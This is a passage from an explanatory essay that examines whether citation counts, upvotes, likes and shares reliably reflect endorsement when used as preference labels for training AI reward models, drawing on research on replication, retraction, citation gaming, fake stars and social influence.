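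By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Criticism doesn't explain the gap, because when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read a large sample of the citations that appeared after the failures became public, only 12% acknowledged the failure to replicate.

Critics object to classifying replications as either successes or failures. Replications with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 provide almost the same evidence, but the first counts as a success and the second as a failure. A single replication can also miss a real effect by chance. The objection has some force here because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result weakens without the cut-off. When they instead used the size of the replicated effect relative to the original, they estimated that papers whose effects fully replicated had 85 fewer citations than papers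 whose effects vanished, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Other analyses have found no gap. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concludes that citations do not predict whether psychology findings replicate. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* quotes a 2020 analysis in which papers that failed to replicate "circulate through the literature as quickly as replicating papers". So it seems unsettled whether unreliable findings attract more citations, but none of this work finds that reliable findings do, which is what a developer would want from a reward signal.

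Before researchers repeated the studies in the same 80 papers, experts bet on which findings would hold up, and they predicted this well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that the papers the experts doubted had more citations. This result is less discussed, but it is more relevant to endorsement because a bet is a fairly direct measure of whether someone believes a finding. However, the bettors were not the people who had cited the papers, and 80 papers is a small sample. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. If interesting results also attract citations, rewarding citation counts would to some extent favor interesting findings over believable ones.

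Scientists seem to react to failed replications eventually. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in citations after a failed replication, but Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, examined 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average citation decline of 14% over 14 years, with the loss growing over time. Theirs is the better estimate because the sample is larger. At that rate, a paper on course for 100 more citations would still get about 86.

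### Papers that journals have withdrawn

When a paper is retracted, the journal itself announces that nobody should rely on it, and the effect on citations is larger. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) reports an estimate by Kühberger and colleagues that retraction cuts citations by about 60% compared with papers that remain in good standing. Many authors therefore withhold citations from work they know to be discredited, which is evidence that citing has something to do with approval.

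Few of the citations a paper receives after its retraction warn readers about it. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) summarises work by Hsiao and Schneider, who found that only 5.4% of the later passages citing retracted papers in a large biomedical archive mentioned the retraction. In radiation oncology, Hamilton found that 92% of 358 such citations treated the retracted article as legitimate. Usually, the citing author doesn't know about the retraction or doesn't mention it.

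Citations made after a paper's retraction are unevenly distributed. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) followed 397 retracted papers and found that 53% were cited at least once by work published a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, but a single paper had 637 of the 2,210. Publicity may be part of the reason. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that retracted papers with a lot of media attention went on to gain citations, perhaps because researchers were discussing what had gone wrong, or because some had seen the coverage but not the retraction.

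Authors who rely on a paper without knowing it was retracted often do endorse its view, since they would presumably withdraw the citation if they found out. But the citation stays in the count permanently, even if the reason for it has gone or its author changes their mind a week later.

Retracted papers are a small part of the literature. A developer can remove most of them by checking a database, but nobody keeps a comparable list of papers that specialists have quietly stopped believing.

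### Two papers with equal counts

Two hypothetical papers, A and B, were published in the same field and month and have 100 citations each. A describes a dependable result, and B describes a surprising one that later failed to replicate.

| What the citing author thought | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Built on it and had good reason to think it right | 25 | 8 |
| Mentioned it and had good reason to think it right | 35 | 17 |
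| Relied on it without knowing that it had failed to replicate | 0 | 15 |
| Mentioned it without forming a judgement | 37 | 50 |
| Disputed it or reported the failure | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |

Sixty authors endorse paper A. Forty endorse paper B, and fifteen of them would probably change their minds if they knew about the failed replication. Citation totals don't show any of this. A perfect detector of open criticism would flag 3% of A's citations and 10% of B's, so both papers would still look broadly accepted.

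The papers can't form a pair while their citation counts are equal. Suppose B then gains 50 citations from authors who have no opinion about it, because its surprising result is convenient to mention in introductions. B now leads by 150 to 100. The gap is a third of the higher count, so the pair passes Tong and colleagues' filter, with B labelled "preferred". Training then pushes the reward model to score B's text above A's, although A still has 60 endorsements to B's 40.

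One wrong label among 720,341 has little effect, but many errors of the same kind would not cancel out. B got its extra citations because it was surprising, and a reward model trained on many such pairs would learn to score surprising claims higher.

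## Citations and votes given for strategic reasons

Authors also cite to gain something, such as an editor's favour or a higher citation count, regardless of what they think of the cited work. In the mildest cases, they cite likely reviewers as a small favour, and these citations may be mostly sincere. At the other extreme, companies sell citations in bulk, and nobody judges the cited paper.

### Favours and demands

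The mildest form of strategic citation is citing people who might review the paper. An author choosing between two equally good references may pick the likely reviewer's and sincerely approve of it. When the reference is less relevant, its merits have less to do with the choice. In *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, a survey of US academics, Fong and Wilhite (2017) found that 15% admitted to favouring prestigious journals when choosing references for grant proposals, even when the articles were of marginal importance. There is little systematic evidence that padding a paper's references sways editors, but some authors think it does.

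Authors who cite their own earlier work nearly always endorse it, so self-citations probably satisfy assumption 1 better than most citations do. But a citation count is supposed to show what other people think, and a self-citation shows only the author's own approval, which was already expected. Self-citation is legitimate when the earlier work is relevant, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an author cited it because it was needed or to raise a count.

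Citations that editors demand are further from honest judgement. In coercive citation, an editor tells an author to cite the editor's journal more, without identifying a gap in the references or a particular article to add. Wilhite and Fong measured this in a 2012 paper in *Science*. According to The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations*, 40% of the 6,672 respondents knew of the practice, and half of those had experienced it. More than half of the respondents would add superfluous citations. Fong and Wilhite describe this as the share who would pad a paper before submitting it to a journal known for coercion, whereas The Scholarly Kitchen's *When journal editors coerce authors to self cite* (2012) reported it as the share who would give in to an editor's demand. If Fong and Wilhite's description is right, many of these citations are added before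 any editor asks for them.

Their later survey covered 18 disciplines and drew about 12,000 responses, of which 14.1% reported coercion. The survey added fields such as medicine and physics, where coercion was mostly rarer, to the original ones, so the total doesn't mean that coercion had declined since 2012. Over 90% of respondents thought the practice inappropriate, yet more than 40% would pad a paper with citations in advance.

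Only about one in ten of the people contacted for the 2012 survey replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The Scholarly Kitchen's discussion of the survey adds that respondents were recalling events from up to five years earlier, and that many of the accused journals were named by only one person. These are good reasons to distrust the list of named journals, but the errors would have to be very large for coercion to be negligible.

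Coercion varies a great deal by field. In the later survey, the odds that a marketing academic had experienced it were 3.9 times the average across disciplines, while the odds for a physicist were 0.3 times the average. Coercion is therefore less of a concern for Tong and colleagues, whose citation pairs come mostly from physics. However, Fong and Wilhite found that higher-ranked journals were more likely to have coerced authors, even among the top 30 in each discipline. They can't tell whether highly ranked journals coerce more or whether coercion helped raise their rank. In either case, the coerced citations go disproportionately to papers in journals that are already well cited.

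Reviewers make such demands too. *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, a study of bias in peer review, cites a survey of 220 environmental health researchers in which 22.7% had received reviews asking for unnecessary references to the reviewer's own work. An author who complies may think the added papers are good but had already decided that the article didn't need them.

### Groups that cite one another

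A citation cartel is a group of authors or editors who agree to raise one another's citation counts. For example, some editors have recommended that their authors cite articles in the other editors' journals. Checks for self-citation alone do not detect this.

Paper mills, businesses that fabricate papers and sell them to researchers who want more publications, do something similar on a larger scale. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 papers retracted in 2022. Over 90% of them came from three Chinese mills, and more than 40% cited one another. Mills also offer citations as a bribe. *Fake publications in biomedical science* reproduces an email in which a mill promised to cite an editor's journal in return for faster publication. For each accepted article, the mill also offered the editor $1,000 times the journal's impact factor, a measure of how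 often people cite its recent articles. At an impact factor of 2.36, the editor would earn $2,360 an article. The promised citations would raise the impact factor, and therefore the fee.

Estimates of how many papers come from paper mills are uncertain. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model to recognise the titles and abstracts of retracted mill papers, then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers. It flagged 9.87% of them, and the share had also grown in the top tenth of journals. A flag means only that a paper's wording resembles that of the retracted papers. If the model wrongly flagged 3% of genuine papers, those errors would account for roughly 80,000 of the 261,245 flags. The trend is more worrying than the level. Times Higher Education's *‘Sophisticated global networks’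 undermining science, finds study* reports an estimate that suspected mill papers double every 18 months, while all papers double every 15 years.

### Citations for sale

Researchers can also buy citations or generate them with fake papers. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues invented a researcher and a university, then had ChatGPT write 20 articles on fake news under the researcher's name that cited only each other. They uploaded these to preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. Google Scholar, a free search engine that also counts citations, credited the invented researcher with 380 citations and ranked them 36th in the world for "Fake News". Some of the credited papers existed only as entries in the other papers' reference lists. One server later deleted the articles, but Google Scholar still counted their citations.

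Ibrahim and colleagues then contacted a company as this character and bought 50 citations. These cost $300 and arrived within 33 to 40 days, according to a summary by CEF-CFR, a Canadian site. The citations came from five papers, four of them in one chemistry journal. Most of the references listed in the five papers were never cited in the main text. The same papers also cited several real authors in bulk, presumably because they were customers too.

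People buy citations because committees count them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' survey of ten top universities, most of the 574 academics who responded said they consider citations when judging candidates, and over 60% of those who do rely mainly on Google Scholar. Richardson wrote in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (May 2025) that the site appeared to have done nothing about the problem, almost a year after a cat named Larry became the most cited cat on Google Scholar.

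Language models have made citation farming easier. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, collected 2,988 papers from five suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a network where researchers share their work. Many of the recent papers seemed to be machine-written. The study found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists, which almost never happens in honest work of any length. One author got 22 of 27 citations from these groups, and another got 224 of 436. Appearing in such a list doesn't prove that an author paid for citations, since sellers may add other people's papers as camouflage. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes another case, in which someone reworded real preprints and added irrelevant references. The researchers who gained most denied involvement, and one of the people who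 exposed the scheme pointed out that an enemy could use it to discredit a colleague.

So machine-written papers have changed some authors' citation counts, in a few cases drastically, but none of this work shows that they have shifted the totals for a whole field. Invented references also don't always inflate a count. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from ALPSP, a trade body for scholarly publishers, reports that one paper in 277 in early 2026 had at least one fabricated reference, up from one in 458 in 2025. Most of these references are probably mistakes by language models and benefit no one. But the same article describes paper mills that have begun selling citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50.

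### Bought votes and fake stars

Votes are easier to fake than citations because faking a vote doesn't require writing a paper. Sellers of likes, followers and shares on social networks use automated accounts, realistic-looking accounts they control, or paid human users. The best-measured case is GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source software, where users "star" a project to show appreciation or to bookmark it. Sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. Developers also trade stars with one another, and at least one company has offered gifts for them.

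*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was coordinated starring by a group of at least 50 accounts across at least 10 projects, with each project receiving stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days. Sellers who promise fast delivery can hardly avoid producing at least one of these patterns.

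This search found 6 million suspected fake stars. Because sellers also star popular projects to look normal, He and colleagues then kept only projects that had plainly benefited. A project qualified if suspect stars exceeded 10% of its lifetime total and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of its new stars. This left 18,617 projects and 3.81 million suspect stars.

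The evidence that the method works is good but indirect, because nobody can check whether a star is fake. The method detected 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign, and 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Most of the deleted projects were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among the flagged projects that survived, AI projects were the largest group after spam.

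The fake stars in these campaigns were only about 1% of all stars. But in July 2024, the worst month, 16.7% of the projects that received at least 50 stars had run a suspected campaign.

Fake stars attracted few real ones. A 1% rise in a project's fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of a 1% rise in real stars, and with slightly fewer from the third month on. (These are correlations, and careless developers may both buy stars and write software that people don't like.)

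### Wrong labels and new reasons to cheat

Gaming harms a developer who trains on counts in two ways. First, past gaming puts wrong labels in the data. Suppose two matched papers have 30 citations each, and one author buys 25 more. The pair then easily passes Tong and colleagues' filter, and that author's paper gets the label "preferred". Fewer purchases can change a label based on votes. Under Scott and Roberts's 40% rule, a 5-point reply to a 20-point comment is a failure, but three bought upvotes make it a success.

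The number of wrong labels depends partly on which database supplies the citation counts. Ibrahim and colleagues compared five highly suspicious authors with similar but unsuspicious ones. In each author's best year, 96% of the suspicious authors' Google Scholar citations were missing from Scopus, a more selective database, compared with 43% for the others. A developer who uses a selective database therefore avoids many planted citations but also loses many genuine ones.

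The second harm comes later, because training a model on a count gives people who want to influence the model a new reason to raise the count. The social scientist Donald Campbell, whom He and colleagues quote in their opening, warned that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". This has already happened in journal publishing, where some editors began demanding citations once impact factors mattered to publishers and authors. At present, a company that buys upvotes for a comment praising its product reaches the people who read that thread. If developers trained a popular model on those votes, the same purchase might slightly change what the model tells all its users.

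A developer can limit the second harm by using old counts, since people who cited a paper in 2015 weren't trying to influence a language model. But those counts become more out of date over time, and to keep the model current the developer has to collect new ones from people who may know how the counts will be used.

### Whether the errors average out

The view that gaming is rare and its errors cancel has some merit. In *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, 299 of 200,000 articles (0.15%) were systematic reviews that had used retracted mill papers as evidence, and most of those had used just one. This is a minimum, because it covers only mill papers that had been caught. Training can also tolerate random errors. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and 2% of the labels are reversed at random, the labels still favor A 74% of the time, so a reward model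 learns nearly the same preference.

Buying citations is probably very unusual, but padding reference lists isn't. Erdoğan and colleagues cite an estimate that up to about 16% of more than 20,000 biomedical authors may have manipulated reference lists to some degree.

Averaging also fails when gaming is concentrated among the highest counts. Imagine 10,000 papers, of which 200 have earned more than 60 citations. If 100 researchers each buy 50 citations for a different paper that had about 20, only 1% of the papers have bought citations, but they make up a third of those above 60. Keeping only pairs of papers with large citation gaps is otherwise a sensible way to remove noise, but it would select these papers more often.

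Errors from strategic citations and votes don't cancel out when the gamed items resemble one another, because the errors all push the reward model the same way. Scancar and colleagues' model told paper-mill papers from presumably genuine ones with 91% accuracy using only titles and abstracts. A reward model reading the same text could pick up the same style. If mills give their own papers enough citations to outrank genuine ones, it would learn to score that style higher. Nobody seems to have measured whether mill papers win such comparisons, and many may have too few citations to matter.

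For a model trained once on old physics citations, gaming is probably a smaller problem than perfunctory citing.

The second harm is harder to dismiss because every estimate of how rare gaming is was made when a higher count could help someone's career or sell their software, but could not yet change what a widely used model writes.

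## Why people upvote, like and share

Even votes and shares that nobody has bought can violate assumption 1, because people have honest reasons to click that have little to do with whether a view is right. Researchers have asked people about these reasons, logged what they do before they click, and compared what they share with what they believe.

### What each click does

An upvote on Reddit or Stack Exchange is usually anonymous. Voters can't use it to flatter an author or impress their friends, so it is more sincere than a public act, but they also lose nothing by voting carelessly. Votes determine which items other readers see first, so some people upvote an item only because they think it deserves more readers.

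*Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) reports interviews with users of a subreddit that asks people to upvote unpopular opinions and downvote popular ones. Some users knew this rule but still voted as they would elsewhere, and one said, "I tend to [upvote] on the ones that I agree with". Agreement therefore motivates some users strongly enough that they ignore the subreddit's rule. The interviews also suggest that Reddit users generally upvote what they want to see more of, including things they just find fun.

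The wording of a post affects its votes too. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *The Language of Approval*, analysed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, adjusting for the author's reputation, the timing and the community. Posts that invited broad discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. Clear writing also helped, and tentative wording hurt. Readers may upvote a clear post partly because they can see that it is right. The penalty for tentative wording is more worrying, since an author who writes "probably" about something uncertain is being accurate. (These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured affects both wording and votes.)

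A like is less private, because the post's author can often see who gave it, so people can use likes to thank or encourage a friend. On X, formerly Twitter, everyone could see who had liked a post until June 2024, when the company hid likers' names from everyone except the author. If embarrassment had been holding people back, posts that were risky to like publicly should then have gained likes. Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, tested this with 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts. They compared politicians, political influencers, OnlyFans performers and people listed as extremists with safer accounts, such as actors and gamers, and found no detectable extra rise in likes for the risky accounts.

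This suggests that fear of public embarrassment doesn't distort likes much, which is mildly good news for anyone who uses them as data. But the study covers only four weeks after the change, and it can't show what people would do if a post's author couldn't see their likes either.

When people share an item, their followers see their name attached to it. This gives them a reason to avoid things they think are false or foolish and to choose things their followers will enjoy. A share therefore depends partly on the sharer's guess about how others will react, much as a persuasive citation does in Gilbert's theory.

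### What sharers say they mean

The best evidence that shares express endorsement comes from asking the people who share. *What Do Retweets Indicate?* (Metaxas, Mustafaraj and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 316 people about retweeting, Twitter's form of sharing. Of these, 94% said it mattered that the message interested them, about three quarters that they agreed with it, and over two thirds that they endorsed it.

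Among journalists, 57% said agreement mattered, compared with 75% of everyone else. Some Twitter users state in their profiles that retweets are not endorsements, and about half of these users were people in the media. Metaxas and colleagues argue that these disclaimers support the usual reading of a retweet as an endorsement, because people would not need them if others didn't read retweets that way.

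That seems right about how most people interpret a retweet, but the survey is weaker evidence about why people retweet. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts, and 43% had a master's degree or higher. Respondents also described their general standards, which people don't always follow when scrolling through a feed.

Some people share to help the people who receive the item. In *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025), adults of low socioeconomic status described sharing as a moral duty to warn others about dangers such as financial scams, and they put this duty above certainty that the warning was true. Someone who thinks a warning has a one-in-five chance of being true may reasonably forward it. They are then endorsing a weaker claim than the one in the message, namely that the risk is worth knowing about. Still, several participants regretted sharing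 information that turned out to be false, and took steps to correct it. By the rough test of whether people would want to take back a share if it proved false, some of these shares come quite close to endorsement.

### Sharing and voting without reading

People often share links without opening them, and they can't endorse an argument they haven't read. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), a team led by S. Shyam Sundar analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. People had not opened about 75% of the links they forwarded. This was more common for politically extreme content and for content that matched the sharer's own politics.

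According to NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, the team concentrated on links with more than 2,395 shares, so the figure is weaker evidence about obscure articles. Eugene Cho Snyder, the study's second author, adds that some people may have read the article in another way before sharing it. Such readers would have to account for a very large number of shares to change the overall picture.

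Someone who shares an article without opening it may sincerely agree with its headline, trust the newspaper, or support the side the headline favours. None of these reasons means that they approve of the article itself.

Reddit voters behave similarly. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) used a browser extension to log everything 309 volunteers did on the site for a year. The volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, and for 73% of them they had opened neither the content nor the comments before voting. Almost a third of the voters opened either one first less than a fifth of the time.

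This matters less to developers who train on comments, as Scott and Roberts do. Reddit normally shows a comment's text next to its voting buttons, so voters have probably read at least some of it. The volunteers also cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts.

### Sharing what one could tell is false

Even people who have read a claim may share it without believing it. In the first experiment in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), about a thousand Americans saw 36 actual news headlines. Half were true and half false, and half favoured Democrats and half Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to say either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would consider sharing it. The table shows how each property of a headline affected how often people said yes.

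| Question | Headline is true | Headline favours the participant's party |
|---|---:|---:|
| Is it accurate? | +55.9 points | +10.1 points |
| Would you consider sharing it? | +5.9 points | +19.3 points |

People could tell true headlines from false ones quite well, but a headline's truth had little effect on whether they were willing to share it. If the effects of truth and party fit add up, people are about 13 points more willing to share a false headline that suits their party than a true one that doesn't. One false headline claimed that police had arrested over 500 migrants with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51.1% would consider sharing it.

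People may share false headlines because they care more about their party than about the truth or, as Pennycook and colleagues argue, because they care about accuracy but don't think about it while using social media. In a later experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. From the change in sharing, they estimated that inattention explained 51% of the willingness to share false headlines and mistaken belief 33%. The remaining 16% came from people who recognised that a headline was false and were willing to share it anyway.

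The evidence that attention matters has held up well. Pennycook and Rand, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 of their group's relevant experiments, with 26,863 participants. Reminding people about accuracy improved the quality of the news they were willing to share, mainly by making them less willing to share false headlines. These experiments mostly measured intentions, but Pennycook and colleagues also messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to untrustworthy sites and asked them to rate one headline. The quality of the news those users shared afterwards improved.

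If Pennycook and colleagues are right, most people who share false headlines would reject them if they thought about it, so their shares misrepresent what they value. But a developer who has only the share count can't tell a careless share from a considered one.

Belief still affects sharing. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026), Chinese readers were more willing to share a false claim when they had misjudged it as true. They judged each claim before saying whether they would share it, which may have made them think about accuracy. Sharing probably depends least on belief when nobody has mentioned accuracy, as is normal on social media.

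### Outrage and the reward of being liked

Likes also influence what people write. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to detect moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed about 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. This effect is small but could build up over time.

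Two experiments with 240 people tested whether feedback caused the change. On each of 30 turns, participants chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet to "post" in a simulated network, with an incentive to collect likes. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants learned to choose them more often. Because the experimenters gave participants this goal, the experiments show that people can learn to express outrage for likes, but not how often they do so in ordinary life.

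The people who like an outraged post may sincerely agree with its moral judgement. But likes were already a reward signal for human writers before anyone used them to train a model, so a developer who collects popular posts gets text that writers partly adapted to earn likes.

Brady and colleagues measured only the outrage people expressed, which may differ from what they felt. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, a related team asked Twitter users, soon after they posted, how outraged they were. Observers who read the posts consistently inferred more outrage than the users reported. A model that interpreted posts as these observers did would overestimate how angry people are.

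*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) summarises evidence that strongly arousing emotions, such as awe and anger, help content spread, while sadness hinders it. Two views with equal support could therefore get very different share counts if one angers people and the other saddens them.

### Who votes, and what silence means

A count includes only the people who clicked. Of the 2,162 people who answered a questionnaire for *GuessTheKarma* (2018), 63.4% said they voted on Reddit posts, but only 12.9% said they voted on the page of new posts, where early votes can affect what later readers see. About half of the volunteers in Glenski and colleagues' study voted in under 1% of their interactions with the site. People who write may be rarer still. Under the old 90-9-1 rule of thumb, 90% of Wikipedia's users only read it, 9% edit and 1% create.

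Opinion polls also leave out almost everyone, but they work if the people they reach resemble the rest. People who upvote or share choose to do so, and they may not resemble the readers who stay silent. Sundar's team found, for instance, that partisans on both sides shared unopened links more than politically neutral users did.

Many people evidently believe posts they don't want to share, so a lack of shares doesn't show disbelief. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), between 40% and 61% of participants believed each false post, but the average sharing rate was only 6.8% for posts about conflict between the sexes and 14.9% for posts about conflict between generations.

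Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts. Six hundred agree with post A and 300 agree with post B, but B makes its supporters angrier. If 5% of A's supporters share it and 15% of B's do, A gets 30 shares and B gets 45. In a matched pair, B would then be labeled "preferred", although A has twice as many supporters.

A lack of votes would be more informative if developers knew how many people saw an item without voting on it, but vote totals don't include this. Under Scott and Roberts's 40% rule, a good reply that hardly anyone saw counts as a failure, just like a bad reply that thousands read.

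### Votes on technical questions

Votes should work best where people are answering a narrow question and can check the answer. Stack Overflow, the Stack Exchange site for programmers, is a good example because readers can run the code. Its voters also report sensible motives. In a survey for *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020), only 12.9% of voters said they voted to earn the site's voting badges. The main alternative in the survey was that feedback on other people's work is important, which some voters may have chosen because it reflects well on them.

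*BigCodeArena* (2025) provides good evidence that crowds can judge code when they can test it. People on this platform run two programs written by AI models and then compare them. Two experienced programmers rejudged 470 of these comparisons and agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). However, these voters compared both options directly, while people can upvote an answer on Stack Overflow without comparing it to another.

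The results for Stack Overflow are mixed. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025) found that the site's users seem to pay more attention to answers with better code. But *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) found that 239 (45%) of the 536 accepted answers about security it examined were insecure. It concluded that votes and reputation do not reliably help readers tell secure answers from insecure ones.

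These findings are compatible because insecure code often works. Someone who upvotes it after seeing it work is sincerely saying that it solved their problem, but may never have considered whether it was safe. Some errors are also hard to spot, even for people who test answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 participants failed to identify incorrect programming answers 39% of the time, although all of them had copied or tested part of at least one solution.

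Technical answers also go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they studied were probably obsolete when first posted, so the problem is not only that answers keep the votes they received when they were correct. After someone pointed out that an answer was obsolete, its author or another user updated it in only 20.5% of cases.

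Even programmers and mathematicians don't always vote on correctness alone. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) points out that a question often has several good answers, so choosing the best may be subjective. The accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time, perhaps because longer answers explain more or look more thorough.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's choices stated standards could explain. They collected 317 million judgements in seven fields, including votes on Stack Overflow and its mathematics counterpart, and compared models that predicted the judgements from explicit criteria with models that could also learn from the full text. Depending on the task, the explicit criteria did not account for 8% to 26% of the predictable preference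 in mathematics and 8% to 28% in software. Across the fields, the criteria explained community votes less well than experts' selections.

The unexplained part might be good judgement that people can't put into words, and a developer could reasonably want a model to learn it. Spangher and colleagues tried to remove misleading influences, such as the time of posting, but they don't claim to have shown that what remains is tacit knowledge. Developers can test the winning answers on a programming site to see where voters chose wrongly, but they have no comparable test for a popular comment about how people should live.

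## Prestige and the influence of earlier counts

Assumption 2 is that people who cite or upvote an item make up their own minds about it. If most of them took their opinion from someone else, 500 endorsements would be weaker evidence than they appear, even if all were sincere. The assumption is doubtful for popular items and famous authors, because people can usually see the count or the name before they judge.

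### Why separate judgements are worth more

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out why a crowd can be wiser than its members. Suppose people choose between two papers, one of which is better, and each person has a 60% chance of picking it. A majority of 11 such people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. People who judge separately make different mistakes, and the mistakes mostly cancel out. (If each person were right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic would make the majority of 101 wrong 98% of the time.)

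Now suppose that 100 of the 101 copy the first person. The vote is unanimous, which looks more convincing than a split of 61 to 40, but it is right only 60% of the time.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If every two judgements have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ judgements is as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 500 judgements are worth about 10 independent ones, and no number of extra people would raise this above 10. People don't have to copy one another for this to happen, since those who learned a subject from the same source share its errors. In Greenberg's β amyloid network, for example, most of the citation chains ran through a single review.

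### How luck becomes a lead

Cumulative advantage is the tendency of items with high counts or high-status authors to gain further counts for that reason. The simplest model of it is an urn model, which mathematicians usually describe with coloured balls but which works just as well with papers. Two equally good papers, A and B, start with no citations. Each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to its current count plus one, so if A has $a$ citations and B has $b$, the next one goes to A with probability

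$$\frac{a+1}{a+b+2}.$$

A and B are equally likely to get the first citation. If A gets it, A's chance of getting the second is two in three. After two citations, A therefore leads 2–0 with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, B leads 2–0 with the same probability, and they are tied 1–1 with probability 1/3.

This pattern continues. The order of the citations doesn't affect the probability: A, A, B has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and A, B, A has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. In general, any particular order that gives A $k$ citations out of $n$ has probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$. Multiplying this by the number of such orders gives

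$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

After 100 citations, every split is equally likely, so 100–0 is as probable as 50–50. As citations accumulate, A's share settles at a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Half the time, the leader ends up with over 75% of the citations. Someone who looked only at the final counts would see a large and stable lead, and might reasonably take it for a consensus.

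A developer who built matched pairs from such papers would label differences due to luck as preferences. If two equally good papers share 100 citations, the leader needs at least 59 to pass Tong and colleagues' filter. This happens 83% of the time in the urn model, but would happen only 9% of the time if each citation were a separate coin toss.

Pure luck does limited damage, though, because random errors in the labels mostly cancel out over many pairs. The urn model is also an extreme case, because it assumes that people ignore the papers' content. Finding out how close real people come to this requires experiments.

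### A first vote chosen at random

Ordinary voting data can't show whether high scores attract votes, because a comment with a high score may just be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, solved this by choosing the first vote at random. Each new comment on a news site similar to Reddit automatically received an upvote, a downvote or neither. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

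A planted upvote made the first person who saw the comment 32% more likely to upvote it too. By the end, these comments scored 25% higher on average than comments with no planted vote. Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect. They also made the first viewer more likely to upvote, apparently to correct a vote that seemed unfair (UPI, 2013). But Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that other users added downvotes of their own, and the two reactions cancelled out.

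The planted votes brought in more voters, so the upvotes might have worked just by drawing attention to a comment, with later voters still judging for themselves. But Taylor and his co-authors also found that the same groups of users gave a higher proportion of upvotes, and found little evidence that the votes had attracted a different sort of person. They concluded that some people's opinions had changed.

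An extra 25% is enough to change some labels. Under Scott and Roberts's 40% rule, a reply to a 50-point comment is a failure if it would score 17 points, but an average boost would raise it to about 21 and make it a success. The Stanford dataset's rule that the preferred comment must be the later one does not prevent this, because a later comment can also get a lucky first vote.

Still, a boost of this size is far smaller than the runaway leads in the urn model, and further early votes may add little. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which he and his colleagues planted positive ratings on product reviews. Reviews given four planted ratings later received 19% more positive ratings from other people than reviews given none, but no more than reviews given one.

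### Parallel music markets

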